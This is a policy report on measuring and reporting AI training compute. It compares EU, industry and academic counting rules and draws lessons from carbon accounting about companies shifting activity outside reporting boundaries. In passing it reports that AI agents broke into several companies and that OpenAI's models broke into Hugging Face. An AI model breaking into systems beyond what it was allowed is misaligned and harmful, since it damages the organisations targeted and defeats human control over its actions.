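But the explanation might be an efficient training method instead of a false report, so this check relies on the same link between compute and capability that critics of compute thresholds doubt. It also requires access to the model, so it can't detect a model that a developer uses only internally.

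Employees may know about false figures and secret training runs. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider whether this protection is enough for staff at AI developers and cloud companies. Whistleblowers are one of the few sources that could reveal a hidden run inside a company's own data centre. But a regulator can't control when they report, and silence from employees isn't evidence that a company has complied.

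A more ambitious proposal is to build activity logs into the chips and have inspectors check them regularly. This could in principle catch both kinds of misreporting, but Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology wasn't yet available and that governments, chip makers and developers would all have to cooperate.

### Objections to relying on cloud providers

Confidentiality is a concern. Cloud companies generally promise not to inspect customers' code or data unless they need to keep a system running or the law compels them. Compute accounting can be done without inspecting either, but usage records might still reveal when a developer was training its next model. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers could keep most records to themselves and contact the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect customers better,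 but the regulator would depend on the provider's judgement.

Foreign customers may also fear that a government would use the system for spying. China's intelligence law requires companies to assist the state when asked, and in 2022 the US government used surveillance powers to access more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts.

Regulators also lack the legal authority for much of this. The AI Act and the three US state laws put reporting duties on developers, not on the cloud companies that serve them. The emergency powers behind the US plan to identify cloud customers applied only to foreigners, so a scheme for domestic developers would probably need new legislation. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for usage records to support their declared figures, but a dishonest developer could choose not to ask.

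The problem is worse for the EU because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The Commission would often need another government's help or have to enforce its rules abroad. Privacy law could also make checks harder, since the EU's highest court has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. A country that imposed strict checks on its own could also lose customers to countries with looser checks. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. But countries have more reason to disagree about AI than about money laundering, because many see AI as a source of economic and military advantage.

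The check is weakest where a developer owns its data centres or has close financial ties to its cloud provider. Google trains models on its own infrastructure, for example, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. In such cases the supposedly independent records come from the developer itself or from a company that profits from its success. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends extra scrutiny for these arrangements, including whistleblower schemes and, if necessary, direct inspections by the regulator. Many of the largest training runs take place under such arrangements, so relying only on cloud companies' records would give regulators the least assurance about the models that concern them most.

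## The case for voluntary or lighter reporting

Some critics accept that outsiders know too little about the most advanced AI models but doubt that detailed mandates are the right solution. They think such rules are premature or more of a burden than the information is worth, and would prefer that companies report voluntarily or under a few light requirements.

This view has had strong backing in Washington. President Trump opposes federal AI legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation but could settle for narrow rules aimed at the main concerns because they need a bill that can survive a veto.

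### What reporting costs, and who pays

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, holds that developers are responsible for making their technology safe, and told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In October 2026 he criticised a draft bill from the developer Anthropic that would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He wrote that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and hurt start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). His forecast is plausible if the threshold never moves, because many start-ups can already afford the roughly $7 million that Erben and colleagues cite for a training run of that size.

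In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader plan for regulating frontier developers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it was received coolly outside the company. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning regulation that an industry or its largest firms have shaped to their own advantage. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for lawyers, auditors and evaluators, so rules that require all three may protect it from smaller rivals.

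That charge applies more to Amodei's plan than to compute reporting, because the plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Calculating a compute total takes little work by comparison, and lawmakers can exempt small companies, as the three state laws do for most of their requirements.

Reporting costs rise when a law requires detail on many models. Developers often make many versions of one base model, each with different post-training. Reporting on all of them "would be extremely expensive and provide limited additional information", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*. The Forum would have developers report only the best version above the threshold in any six months. The risk is that the best version overall may not be the most dangerous. A version trained further on biology could score worse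 on general tests and still be the one a regulator most needs to know about. The Forum would let the developer decide whether to report that version too.

The Forum does not estimate the expense, but a yearly academic survey gives some idea of the effort. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave companies four weeks, and up to two more on request, to answer 100 questions about their flagship models. Seven companies did so, and another declined because its team was too busy. A legal filing would take longer because a false statement could bring a penalty.

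### What a compute figure tells a competitor

Suppose two developers release models with the same test scores, and one discloses that it used a third as much compute as the other. Its rival now knows that a much more efficient training method exists, and roughly how much compute it would save by finding that method or hiring someone who knows it. Publishing the figure before the release would also reveal that a new model was coming and how large it was.

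Wan and colleagues think large investments in compute may lead companies to treat it as a competitive advantage and keep it secret. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on counting emissions from AI services that companies buy, lists the length of a training run among the facts that providers have business reasons to protect, and also describes their hardware utilisation as commercially sensitive.

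A training run's total compute reveals less to competitors than the chip count, hours and utilisation behind it. A competitor who knows only that a run took 10^26 FLOP can't tell whether the developer used a huge cluster for a month or a smaller one for half a year. But anyone checking the total needs those details, so a disclosure that is easier to verify also reveals more to competitors.

Secrecy can hurt companies too. The same white paper cites a study in which public benchmarks overstated the energy needed to run AI models by 4 to 20 times, because they missed efficiency gains that providers achieve at scale. A provider could correct such overestimates by publishing its own figures. Outsiders must likewise estimate training compute when a developer withholds it, although the developer may not mind if their estimates are wrong.

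In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal partly reflects what a developer would accept. Companies would tell only the government about the compute, architecture and data behind current and upcoming training runs. They would also share safety test results, incidents and evidence of dangerous capabilities with independent experts and with other developers that submitted reports themselves.

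Trade secrets are a reason to limit who receives a compute figure, and the EU already does not make the figure public. Companies that report confidentially must still trust the recipient. Kolt and colleagues put the ability to protect sensitive information first among the qualities a government body would need. They also concede that a new technique for controlling a model can be both a safety measure and a commercial secret.

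### Changing methods and inside knowledge

House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that the ideas for legislation in an earlier report by a House AI task force had been "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology. If Congress had turned that report into detailed reporting duties, companies might now be answering outdated questions. The Frontier Model Forum also considers compute a temporary measure and would prefer thresholds based on capabilities once tests for them are good enough.

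The transparency survey shows how quickly the right questions can change. Of the 100 questions in the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and kept only nine unchanged from the year before. They drafted the new set in about three months. Few legislatures could work that fast, but a regulator might if the law set only the basic duty to disclose and let the regulator choose the questions.

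Trump made a simple version of the argument from expertise when he told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into the models because "They're very complex." Officials have certainly missed things. For example, Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models. But they conclude that governments need reports to catch up, because developers know far more than governments do.

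Experts inside a company also help only if managers listen to them. Duball notes that in the same week that Trump praised developers' "self-policing", the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face.

### Voluntary schemes for AI

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on counting compute is the closest thing the industry has to its own voluntary standard. The Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any developer can follow or ignore the guidance, which does not set up a register for filing the results.

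In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process. The OECD opened a reporting framework to go with the code in February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they find risks, secure their models and respond to incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The questionnaire doesn't require a FLOP count for any model.

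The United States has a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release. Trump's 2026 order created a 30-day window in which developers could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The agencies can't approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework for these reviews tests how well a model can hack, and that the White House finished it weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies.

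The White House met its 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The text was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Large companies had read the framework by then, but the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of groups from the left and right that wanted the framework published. Companies that have seen the tests can prepare for them, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that haven't. Sacks's worry about rules that favour large developers therefore also applies to a voluntary scheme if only some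 companies know what it contains.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. They promised independent audits, a board-level committee to review progress, and internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball's account of the agreement does not mention any promise to publish compute or capability figures.

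### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few multi-year records of what AI companies disclose. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. In 2025, 34 of these covered the resources used to build a model, 30 covered the model itself, and 36 covered its use after release.

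For that edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public documents. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average, so a company's willingness to engage strongly affects its result.

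| Edition | Companies scored | Reports submitted by companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | None; researchers used public information | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 | 40.7 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is good evidence for voluntary reporting. When the researchers asked companies to fill in a standard report, the companies published new information on about 17 indicators each, and several revealed for the first time how many FLOP they had used.

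The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers scored a different group of companies and made many questions stricter, which may explain part of the drop. But the number of submitted reports, which does not depend on the scoring, fell by half. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its 2024 model but gave no compute figure in 2025, though it still had one of the three highest scores.

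Compute was among the weakest topics. Companies averaged 26% on the nine questions about it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. Nine of the 13 companies named their compute provider, which is easy to disclose, but only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, published the amount of compute used in the final training run. Wan and colleagues found that companies were least open about the models that, by outside estimates, used the most compute. Regulators care most about these models.

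IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7–8 million. If companies can report compute for projects of that size, the cost of reporting alone is unlikely to explain why developers that spend far more don't report theirs. Trade secrets are a more likely explanation, since a frontier company has more to lose if rivals learn its methods.

Companies disclosed more about capabilities. Twelve of the 13 published test results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report capabilities more than risks because high capability scores help sell a product, while a report on its risks may help someone sue.

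The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The researchers finished scoring before California's law took effect, so the results mostly reflect what companies disclose voluntarily.

### Voluntary carbon reporting before the mandates

Voluntary reporting has a better record in carbon accounting. In the late 1990s, governments were deadlocked over how companies should report emissions, so businesses and environmental groups wrote their own standard, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. More than 90% of the Fortune 500 now use it, according to the Kleinman Center's *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol*. The EU and California could then base their laws on a method companies already knew, which supports the argument for letting voluntary practice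 develop first.

Voluntary reporting spread the method widely, but the totals that companies published were often incomplete, partly because companies could leave out Scope 3. Klaaßen and Stoll's *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (2021) found that corporate reports in the technology sector omitted half of total emissions.

Carbon reporting was voluntary for a decade or two before it became a legal duty, and AI developers may not have that long to settle on a method. So far, their participation in voluntary reporting has also been less steady than that of companies reporting emissions. The comparison is imperfect, because academics publicly score AI developers out of 100 but don't score companies that report emissions this way.

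### Who writes the rules

A voluntary standard can become law, as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol did, so it matters who wrote it. The Kleinman Center report examines how the Protocol makes its decisions. Danny Cullenward, the economist who wrote the report, sits on the Protocol's Independent Standards Board and filed a formal complaint against the organisation. He also holds an appointment at Google. Readers can check his count of who sits on each of the Protocol's bodies against the members' public biographies, but his account of the complaint gives only his side of the dispute.

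The Board decides the substance of each standard, and a Steering Committee above it checks that the process followed the rules.

| Members' background | Independent Standards Board | Steering Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Business or finance | 5 | 8 |
| Academia or research | 4 | 0 |
| Environmental non-profits | 0 | 2 |
| Government or standards bodies | 2 | 1 |

The Board can approve a standard only with a two-thirds vote, which means eight of its 11 members. Any four members can therefore block a proposal, so the five business members can do it on their own, and so can the four academics. Cullenward worries that without environmental groups on the Board, disagreements tend to set business members against scientists, who then look like one more interest group.

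Outsiders also can't see how Board members vote, because the Board uses secret ballots. It has met since September 2024 and its rules require published minutes, but Cullenward found none. Members sign non-disclosure agreements. In January 2026, Cullenward and a colleague complained about the handling of forest carbon rules. The chair of the Steering Committee ruled on the complaint in April and barred them from sharing the response, even with the rest of the Board. The technical groups that advise the Board are more open and publish most of their documents, but new joint groups with the International Organization for Standardization don't have to name their members.

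The dispute over the Protocol's electricity rules shows why companies want a say. In October 2025 the Protocol began consulting on a proposal to tighten market-based figures by making companies match their clean-power purchases to their electricity use hour by hour. Google had long favoured hourly matching, while Amazon and Meta belonged to a coalition that wanted companies to get credit for buying clean power wherever it would cut emissions most. All three run large data centres, so the outcome would affect the emissions they report. They also know a lot about buying clean power at scale, and because they disagreed, each side had a reason to point out weaknesses in the other's approach.

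The Frontier Model Forum has less of this built-in disagreement. The members that Wan and colleagues scored are all developers that might have to report under the rules the Forum recommends, and they would all benefit from a narrower count. The Forum bases its recommendations on "expert consensus", but the guidance does not name the experts or explain how they reached it. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, requires that no single interest group hold a majority when a standard is decided. The Protocol's Board would meet that test, but its Steering Committee would not, and neither would an industry association writing rules for its own members.

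Developers' engineers still need to help write the rules, because they know details that an official who had never trained a large model could easily overlook. For example, training software often repeats calculations to save memory, which adds operations without improving the model. The Forum's advice doesn't always lead to lower totals, either. The Forum recommends counting a low-precision operation the same as a high-precision one, although the low-precision operation takes less work.

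Cullenward's remedies for the Protocol would also suit a compute standard. He wants guaranteed seats for independent scientists and environmental groups, published votes and complaints, and an end to the non-disclosure agreements. A government could also keep the final say, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does over US accounting rules, and treat the Forum's guidance as a technical draft it can change.

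## Whether a boundary can be drawn that activity does not slip across

A company can lower its reported total by doing less of an activity or by arranging the activity to fall outside the reporting boundary, and the report may look the same either way. Rule-writers for training compute have to anticipate how developers will arrange their work once legal duties depend on the total. Companies that report emissions have faced similar choices for two decades, and researchers have studied some of the results.

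### Who counts a shared or leased operation

Suppose two energy companies own a refinery that emits 1 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Company A owns 60% and includes the refinery in its financial accounts. Company B owns 40% and runs it from day to day. The GHG Protocol's three methods divide the direct emissions like this:

| Method | Company A reports | Company B reports |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 600,000 tonnes | 400,000 tonnes |
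| Financial control | 1,000,000 tonnes | 0 |
| Operational control | 0 | 1,000,000 tonnes |

Under the financial control method, the company that can direct the refinery's policies for its own economic benefit reports all of the refinery's direct emissions. Under the operational control method, the company with authority over how the site runs reports them all. Each company chooses its own method. Suppose A has financial control and B has operational control. If A chooses the operational method and B chooses the financial method, neither reports any of the emissions. If they choose the other way round, both report all of them.

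GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) proposes to drop equity share, which only 2% of the companies that disclosed publicly to CDP in 2023 used. It would recommend financial control and define it as whatever a company consolidates in its financial statements. Company A could still choose operational control, but would have to explain why. The draft would also make Scope 3 reporting compulsory, so A would have to list its share of the refinery under Scope 3 as an investment.

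Leases raise the same problem. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a working group member's concern that a company could cut its Scope 1 and 2 totals by leasing assets instead of owning them, without changing emissions. The staff acknowledged this drawback of following the balance sheet, which can leave out short leases. When they polled 42 members in July 2026, 13 still wanted to follow the balance sheet, 9 preferred to assign emissions to whoever has the right to use the asset, 12 wanted the answer to depend on the company's chosen method of control, and 8 abstained. GHG Protocol (2026) estimates that it will publish the draft standard in late 2028, after the public consultation.

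Compute rules avoid this difficulty because they count the total for each model, regardless of who owns the chips. A developer that moves from its own data centre to a rented one reports the same number of FLOP, whereas its Scope 1 and 2 emissions would fall.

The rules still have to define "developer". Casper and colleagues include separate companies in a formal partnership, so that two firms can't each train part of a model and report only their own part. They leave crowdsourced projects, and others with many loosely connected contributors, to more detailed standards.

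### Selling the plant and buying back the bread

If the industrial bakery emits 1,000 tonnes a year across Scopes 1 and 2, it could sell the production line responsible for 600 of them to a neighbour and buy the bread back. Its Scope 1 and 2 total would fall to 400 tonnes, but the ovens would burn as much gas as before. The other 600 tonnes would belong in the bakery's Scope 3, which it doesn't currently have to report.

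The Corporate Standard has a partial remedy. Companies usually measure progress against a base year. Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2026) lists sales and outsourcing among the changes that require a company to recalculate that year's figure. The bakery would lower its base-year total by 600 tonnes too, so it couldn't present the sale as a cut in emissions. But its latest total would still be 400 tonnes, and a reader who looks only at that figure would miss the sale.

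Companies do sell polluting plants in response to environmental pressure. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied 888 sales of polluting industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. They built an index of environmental pressure from signs such as pension fund shareholdings and coverage by rating agencies. A rise of one standard deviation in the index made a sale 54% more likely, but made closing a plant or reducing its pollution only 9–31% more likely.

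The buyers faced less pressure than the sellers. For example, they were more likely to be privately held and less likely to have a rating. Many already had a supply relationship or joint venture with the seller, or formed one afterwards, so the seller kept access to the plant. Combined pollution from the buyers' and sellers' plants did not fall, yet the sellers' environmental ratings more than doubled on average.

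That study concerns industrial pollution in general, not carbon totals. *Out of sight, out of mind*, by Berg, Ma and Streitz, found a similar pattern for carbon. It estimates that sales moved 369 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent to other owners in the years after the Paris climate agreement. The sellers were mostly large European firms, and the buyers attracted less attention. The paper found no evidence that the sellers did more to cut emissions in other ways.

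Neither study isolates the effect of the reporting boundary, since investors and campaigners may press a company to sell a dirty plant regardless of the accounting rules. But both show that work moves towards owners whom fewer people watch. If a disclosure rule ignores compute used by other companies, AI developers could similarly buy training data or model outputs from a firm that regulators aren't watching.

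### What technology companies left out of Scope 3

Companies can also leave an activity out of their reports without moving it. Klaaßen and Stoll (2021), in *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints*, tried to measure how much such omissions matter for 56 large technology companies, 22 in software and services and 34 in hardware. All had answered CDP's questionnaire in 2019, so Klaaßen and Stoll could compare those answers with the companies' published reports.

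Klaaßen and Stoll looked for three kinds of gap. Some companies published a lower Scope 3 figure than they had given CDP. Others reported a category but covered only part of it, for instance by counting direct suppliers but not those suppliers' own suppliers. Others left a relevant category blank. Klaaßen and Stoll filled the second and third kinds of gap with estimates from similar companies, such as median emissions relative to a measure of business activity.

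The companies had reported 360 million tonnes in total, but the corrected figure was 751 million. About half of the missing 391 million came from suppliers and about half from the later life of the products. The correction quadrupled the median company's total. The increases ranged from 0.06% to a factor of 185, so a reader couldn't correct the figures by doubling them all.

The total is probably too high. When a company covered only part of a category but still reported more than its peers, Klaaßen and Stoll kept its figure rather than lowering it. They also did not accept "not significant" as a reason for leaving a category out. Their estimates also can't capture what is unusual about each company.

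The first kind of gap can be measured without such an estimate, because the companies supplied both numbers. Half of them published lower Scope 3 emissions than they had disclosed to CDP, and these differences account for about 60% of the shortfall among software companies. A developer could likewise send a regulator one compute figure and publish a lower one that uses a narrower boundary. Klaaßen and Stoll suggest requiring companies to report the same data everywhere, a rule that would take little effort to apply to compute too.

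In most industries, purchased goods and the use of sold products are among the largest Scope 3 categories, but 30% of the companies gave no figure for the first and 43% gave none for the second. Companies that also followed other voluntary reporting standards did not consistently omit less. Microsoft, Google and Apple, which had made ambitious climate pledges, had gaps below 20%, so more complete reporting was possible, at least for companies with their resources.

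### Setting a limit on what companies may exclude

The current Scope 3 standard requires companies that use it to count all their Scope 3 emissions and to disclose and justify any they exclude. In practice, a company can justify an exclusion by calling the emissions insignificant. GHG Protocol's draft *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (March 2026) would replace that judgement with a rule that companies report at least 95% of their required Scope 3 emissions.

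To show that it has excluded less than 5%, a company would have to estimate all of its required emissions every year. It could use rough methods for this, even where it had better data. If the bakery's required total were 4,000 tonnes, it could leave out up to 200, but it would still have to estimate those 200 tonnes. The working group discussed whether a company that has already estimated the extra emissions should simply report them. It kept the allowance so that companies could concentrate on their largest sources, and 87% of members supported the rule.

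The draft would still let companies leave some emissions from intermediate products and certain investments out of the 5% calculation. Companies would report optional emissions separately from required ones so that they couldn't mix the two.

Newer business models don't fit neatly into the existing categories, so a new Category 16 would cover activities that a company earns money from but never buys, sells or owns, such as deals it brokers or products made under its licence. Most of Category 16 would be optional.

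Under the 5% limit, a company has to know the size of any activity it leaves out. The current rule does not require this, and existing compute rules work more like the current rule.

### Three sets of rules for compute

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is the only one of the three that a regulator uses. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act, but the Commission says it will base enforcement on them. The other two are a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, and the principles from Casper and colleagues, which give the broadest count.

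The EU has two definitions of training compute. For models that don't pose systemic risk, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. To find out whether a model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the provider must use cumulative training compute. The European Commission's general rule for this total is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it also lists things providers may leave out.

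| Compute used for | EU guidelines | Forum's brief | Broadest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data kept private | Count, including discarded samples | No rule | Count |
| Publicly accessible synthetic data | Leave out | No rule | Leave out if others made it and it is free |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | No rule | Count, unless the teacher is open |
| Training a reward model | Leave out | No rule | Count |
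| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Leave out if only people learned from them | Leave out | Count, though basic research is a grey area |
| Evaluations | Leave out if purely diagnostic | No rule | Count, except tests done only for safety |
| Merged models | Count the training of every part | Count every part if the developer trains the result further | Count, unless the parts are open |
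| Repeated calculations to save memory | Leave out | Leave out | Count |

Synthetic data is training material that a model generates, such as worked solutions to maths problems. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the EU rule requires it to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. Developers often filter heavily, so counting only the samples they keep would leave out much of the compute. The rule also applies to private data regardless of who generated it, so buying the data from a contractor doesn't remove its compute from the total.

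Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other material on the web. That is a fair practical reason when someone else published the data. But the exemption has no condition on who published the data or when, so a developer could apparently release its own dataset and then leave it out of its count. Releasing the dataset would also give it to competitors, which is a real disadvantage. Casper and colleagues would still count resources that the developer had recently released.

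Under the EU rule, a developer who distills a model from a teacher model's private outputs counts the compute used to generate those outputs but not the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues cite the Commission in support of counting the teacher's training compute too, but they were working from a draft, and the final guidelines exempt it.

A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission exempts the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't specifically address the compute used to run it. The general rule seems to include running it, because the scores directly shape the finished model. Casper and colleagues don't mention reward models by name, but a rule that counts everything a project uses up would cover them.

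The Commission leaves out failed experiments when they improve the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded branches on the related ground that the final model contains no explicit information from them.

It is unclear how the EU rule treats a developer that trains ten complete models and keeps the best. The reasoning about discarded samples suggests counting all ten, because the developer needed ten to choose from, but the reasoning about failed experiments suggests counting only one. It is also unclear how the rule treats evaluations. A test that only measures a finished model is diagnostic, but developers also use test scores to choose which version to keep training.

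Developers can merge two separately trained models by averaging their parameters. If each model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the EU total for the merged model is 1.2 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum also adds the two figures if the developer then trains the merged model further, but it doesn't address a merged model that receives no more training. It counts models separately if they work together but weren't trained together, such as a chatbot and a safety filter. Under that approach, two models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each could work as one product without either crossing the EU threshold. Casper and colleagues count everything that goes into the final system, so they would add the two together.

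### One model under three counts

Suppose a developer uses this much compute on a new model:

| Activity | FLOP | Parameter updates only | EU rule | Broadest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Post-training | 2 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | 3 × 10^24 | – | Counts | Counts |
| Training the teacher model | 2 × 10^25 | – | – | Counts |
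| Discarded branches | 4 × 10^24 | – | – | Counts |
| **Total** | | **8 × 10^24** | **1.1 × 10^25** | **3.5 × 10^25** |
| **Above 10^25?** | | **No** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

The largest total is more than four times the smallest, although the model and the work behind it are the same. The Forum's brief doesn't mention synthetic data, so the developer could defend either of the two lower totals. Two developers with identical projects might therefore report 8 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25, and both would have followed the guidance.

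The developer could also get below the EU threshold without making the model much weaker. If it published its synthetic data, the total would drop to 8 × 10^24. If it relied more on the teacher and cut pre-training by a third, the total would be 9 × 10^24. Even without these changes, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is close enough to the threshold that an ordinary estimation error could put the model on either side.

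The laws in California, New York and Illinois count the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is close to counting only parameter updates. If only parameter updates counted, a project ten times as large, with every activity scaled up equally, would total 8 × 10^25 FLOP, below the states' threshold of 10^26. Under the broadest rule, the same project would total 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

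### Whether a teacher's compute belongs in the total

The teacher accounts for more than half of the broadest total, so the choice of rule depends mostly on how to treat distillation. The case for counting the teacher's compute is that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities. A regulator who sees only the student's 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP will expect a weaker model than the one the developer built. The developer knows this in advance and can plan accordingly.

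However, if the developer used the teacher to train ten small models, including one that runs on a phone, each student's total would include the teacher's 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cross the EU threshold. A small student usually can't do everything its teacher can, so the rule would cover models that pose little risk. Adding the ten totals would also count the teacher's compute ten times, much as adding companies' Scope 3 emissions counts the same tonne repeatedly.

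Repeated counting does less damage in carbon accounting because the farm that grew the bakery's wheat may report its own emissions directly. Counting the teacher similarly matters less if the developer already reports it separately. A teacher trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be above the EU threshold if the developer put it on the market. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that keeps its teacher internal may therefore be able to leave it out of both counts.

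A sensible compromise would be to report the teacher's compute beside the student's total without adding the two. The regulator could then see that a model with a modest total had a very large teacher, and could ask for evidence of what the student can do. A phone-sized model wouldn't automatically trigger the full set of duties. The GHG Protocol similarly proposes that companies separately list any emissions under their operational control that their main total excludes.

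### The $6 million model

Casper and colleagues offer DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a narrow count. DeepSeek released the model in December 2024, and its reported training cost of about $6 million soon became famous. They object that this figure excludes the cost of training R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek distilled to help produce V3. In their view, the omission made the project look far cheaper than it was.

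They are right that the boundary was narrow, and DeepSeek acknowledged part of this. It had multiplied about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and it stated that the result covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. People who repeated the number often left out that qualification.

The teacher's share is harder to judge because the two models are related. DeepSeek made the published version of R1 by further training V3's base model. If the teacher it used for V3 was similar, the missing compute is mainly that further training rather than a second project of the same size. According to Epoch AI's figures, the reinforcement learning for the closely related R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Including a similar amount for the teacher would raise V3's total by roughly a fifth. The earlier research that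 DeepSeek left out could be the larger omission, but DeepSeek published no figure for it.

V3's pre-training contributed to R1, and R1's outputs then contributed to the finished V3, so adding R1's full total to V3's would count the pre-training twice. Any rule that includes teachers therefore needs to specify how to treat a teacher and student that share a base model.

V3's training took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a fifth more compute would still leave it well below the EU threshold. The narrow boundary had much more effect on what investors and governments believed about the cost of advanced AI than on the model's legal status.

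### Compute outside the final training run

The kind of research that DeepSeek left out probably uses a lot of compute at other developers too. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, most of it on experiments, trial runs and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of models it released. The estimate covers one company in one year, relies partly on press reports about OpenAI's finances, and is in dollars, not FLOP. But even if it is somewhat inaccurate, counting only final runs would leave out a large part of the compute OpenAI used to develop its models.

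A regulator should not necessarily add all of it to each model's total, though. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP on experiments that inform five models. Adding the full amount to every model would count it five times. Dividing it equally would add 2 × 10^25 FLOP to each, which alone would put all five above the EU threshold. Neither result is much evidence of what any one of the models can do. Casper and colleagues accept that some uncertainty is inevitable, because a company never keeps its research completely separate from its products.

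Companies face the same difficulty with shared costs in ordinary accounting, and any formula for dividing them is partly arbitrary. A company-wide total avoids the problem because no one has to assign experiments to particular models. This is a good reason to collect research compute through the kind of company report that Lifland proposes and leave most of it out of the count for each model. The regulator would still learn if a developer was doing much more research than would be expected from its released models.

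### Which omissions to expect

Some exemptions are much easier to exploit than others. A developer that wants a lower total will be drawn to an exemption if the exempt activity still improves the model and can replace activity that counts. Repeating calculations to save memory doesn't improve the model, and neither does running purely diagnostic evaluations, so regulators can exempt both without much risk. Exempting these evaluations also avoids discouraging safety work.

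Teacher models pass both tests because distillation transfers capability directly and a developer can often shift work from the student to the teacher. Such shifts will probably be the most common way to lower an EU total.

Publishing synthetic data can also move training compute outside the reporting boundary, but fewer developers are likely to do it because it helps competitors. Compute spent on discarded branches escapes to the extent that a developer can train many candidates and keep one. Reward models are a smaller loophole of the same kind.

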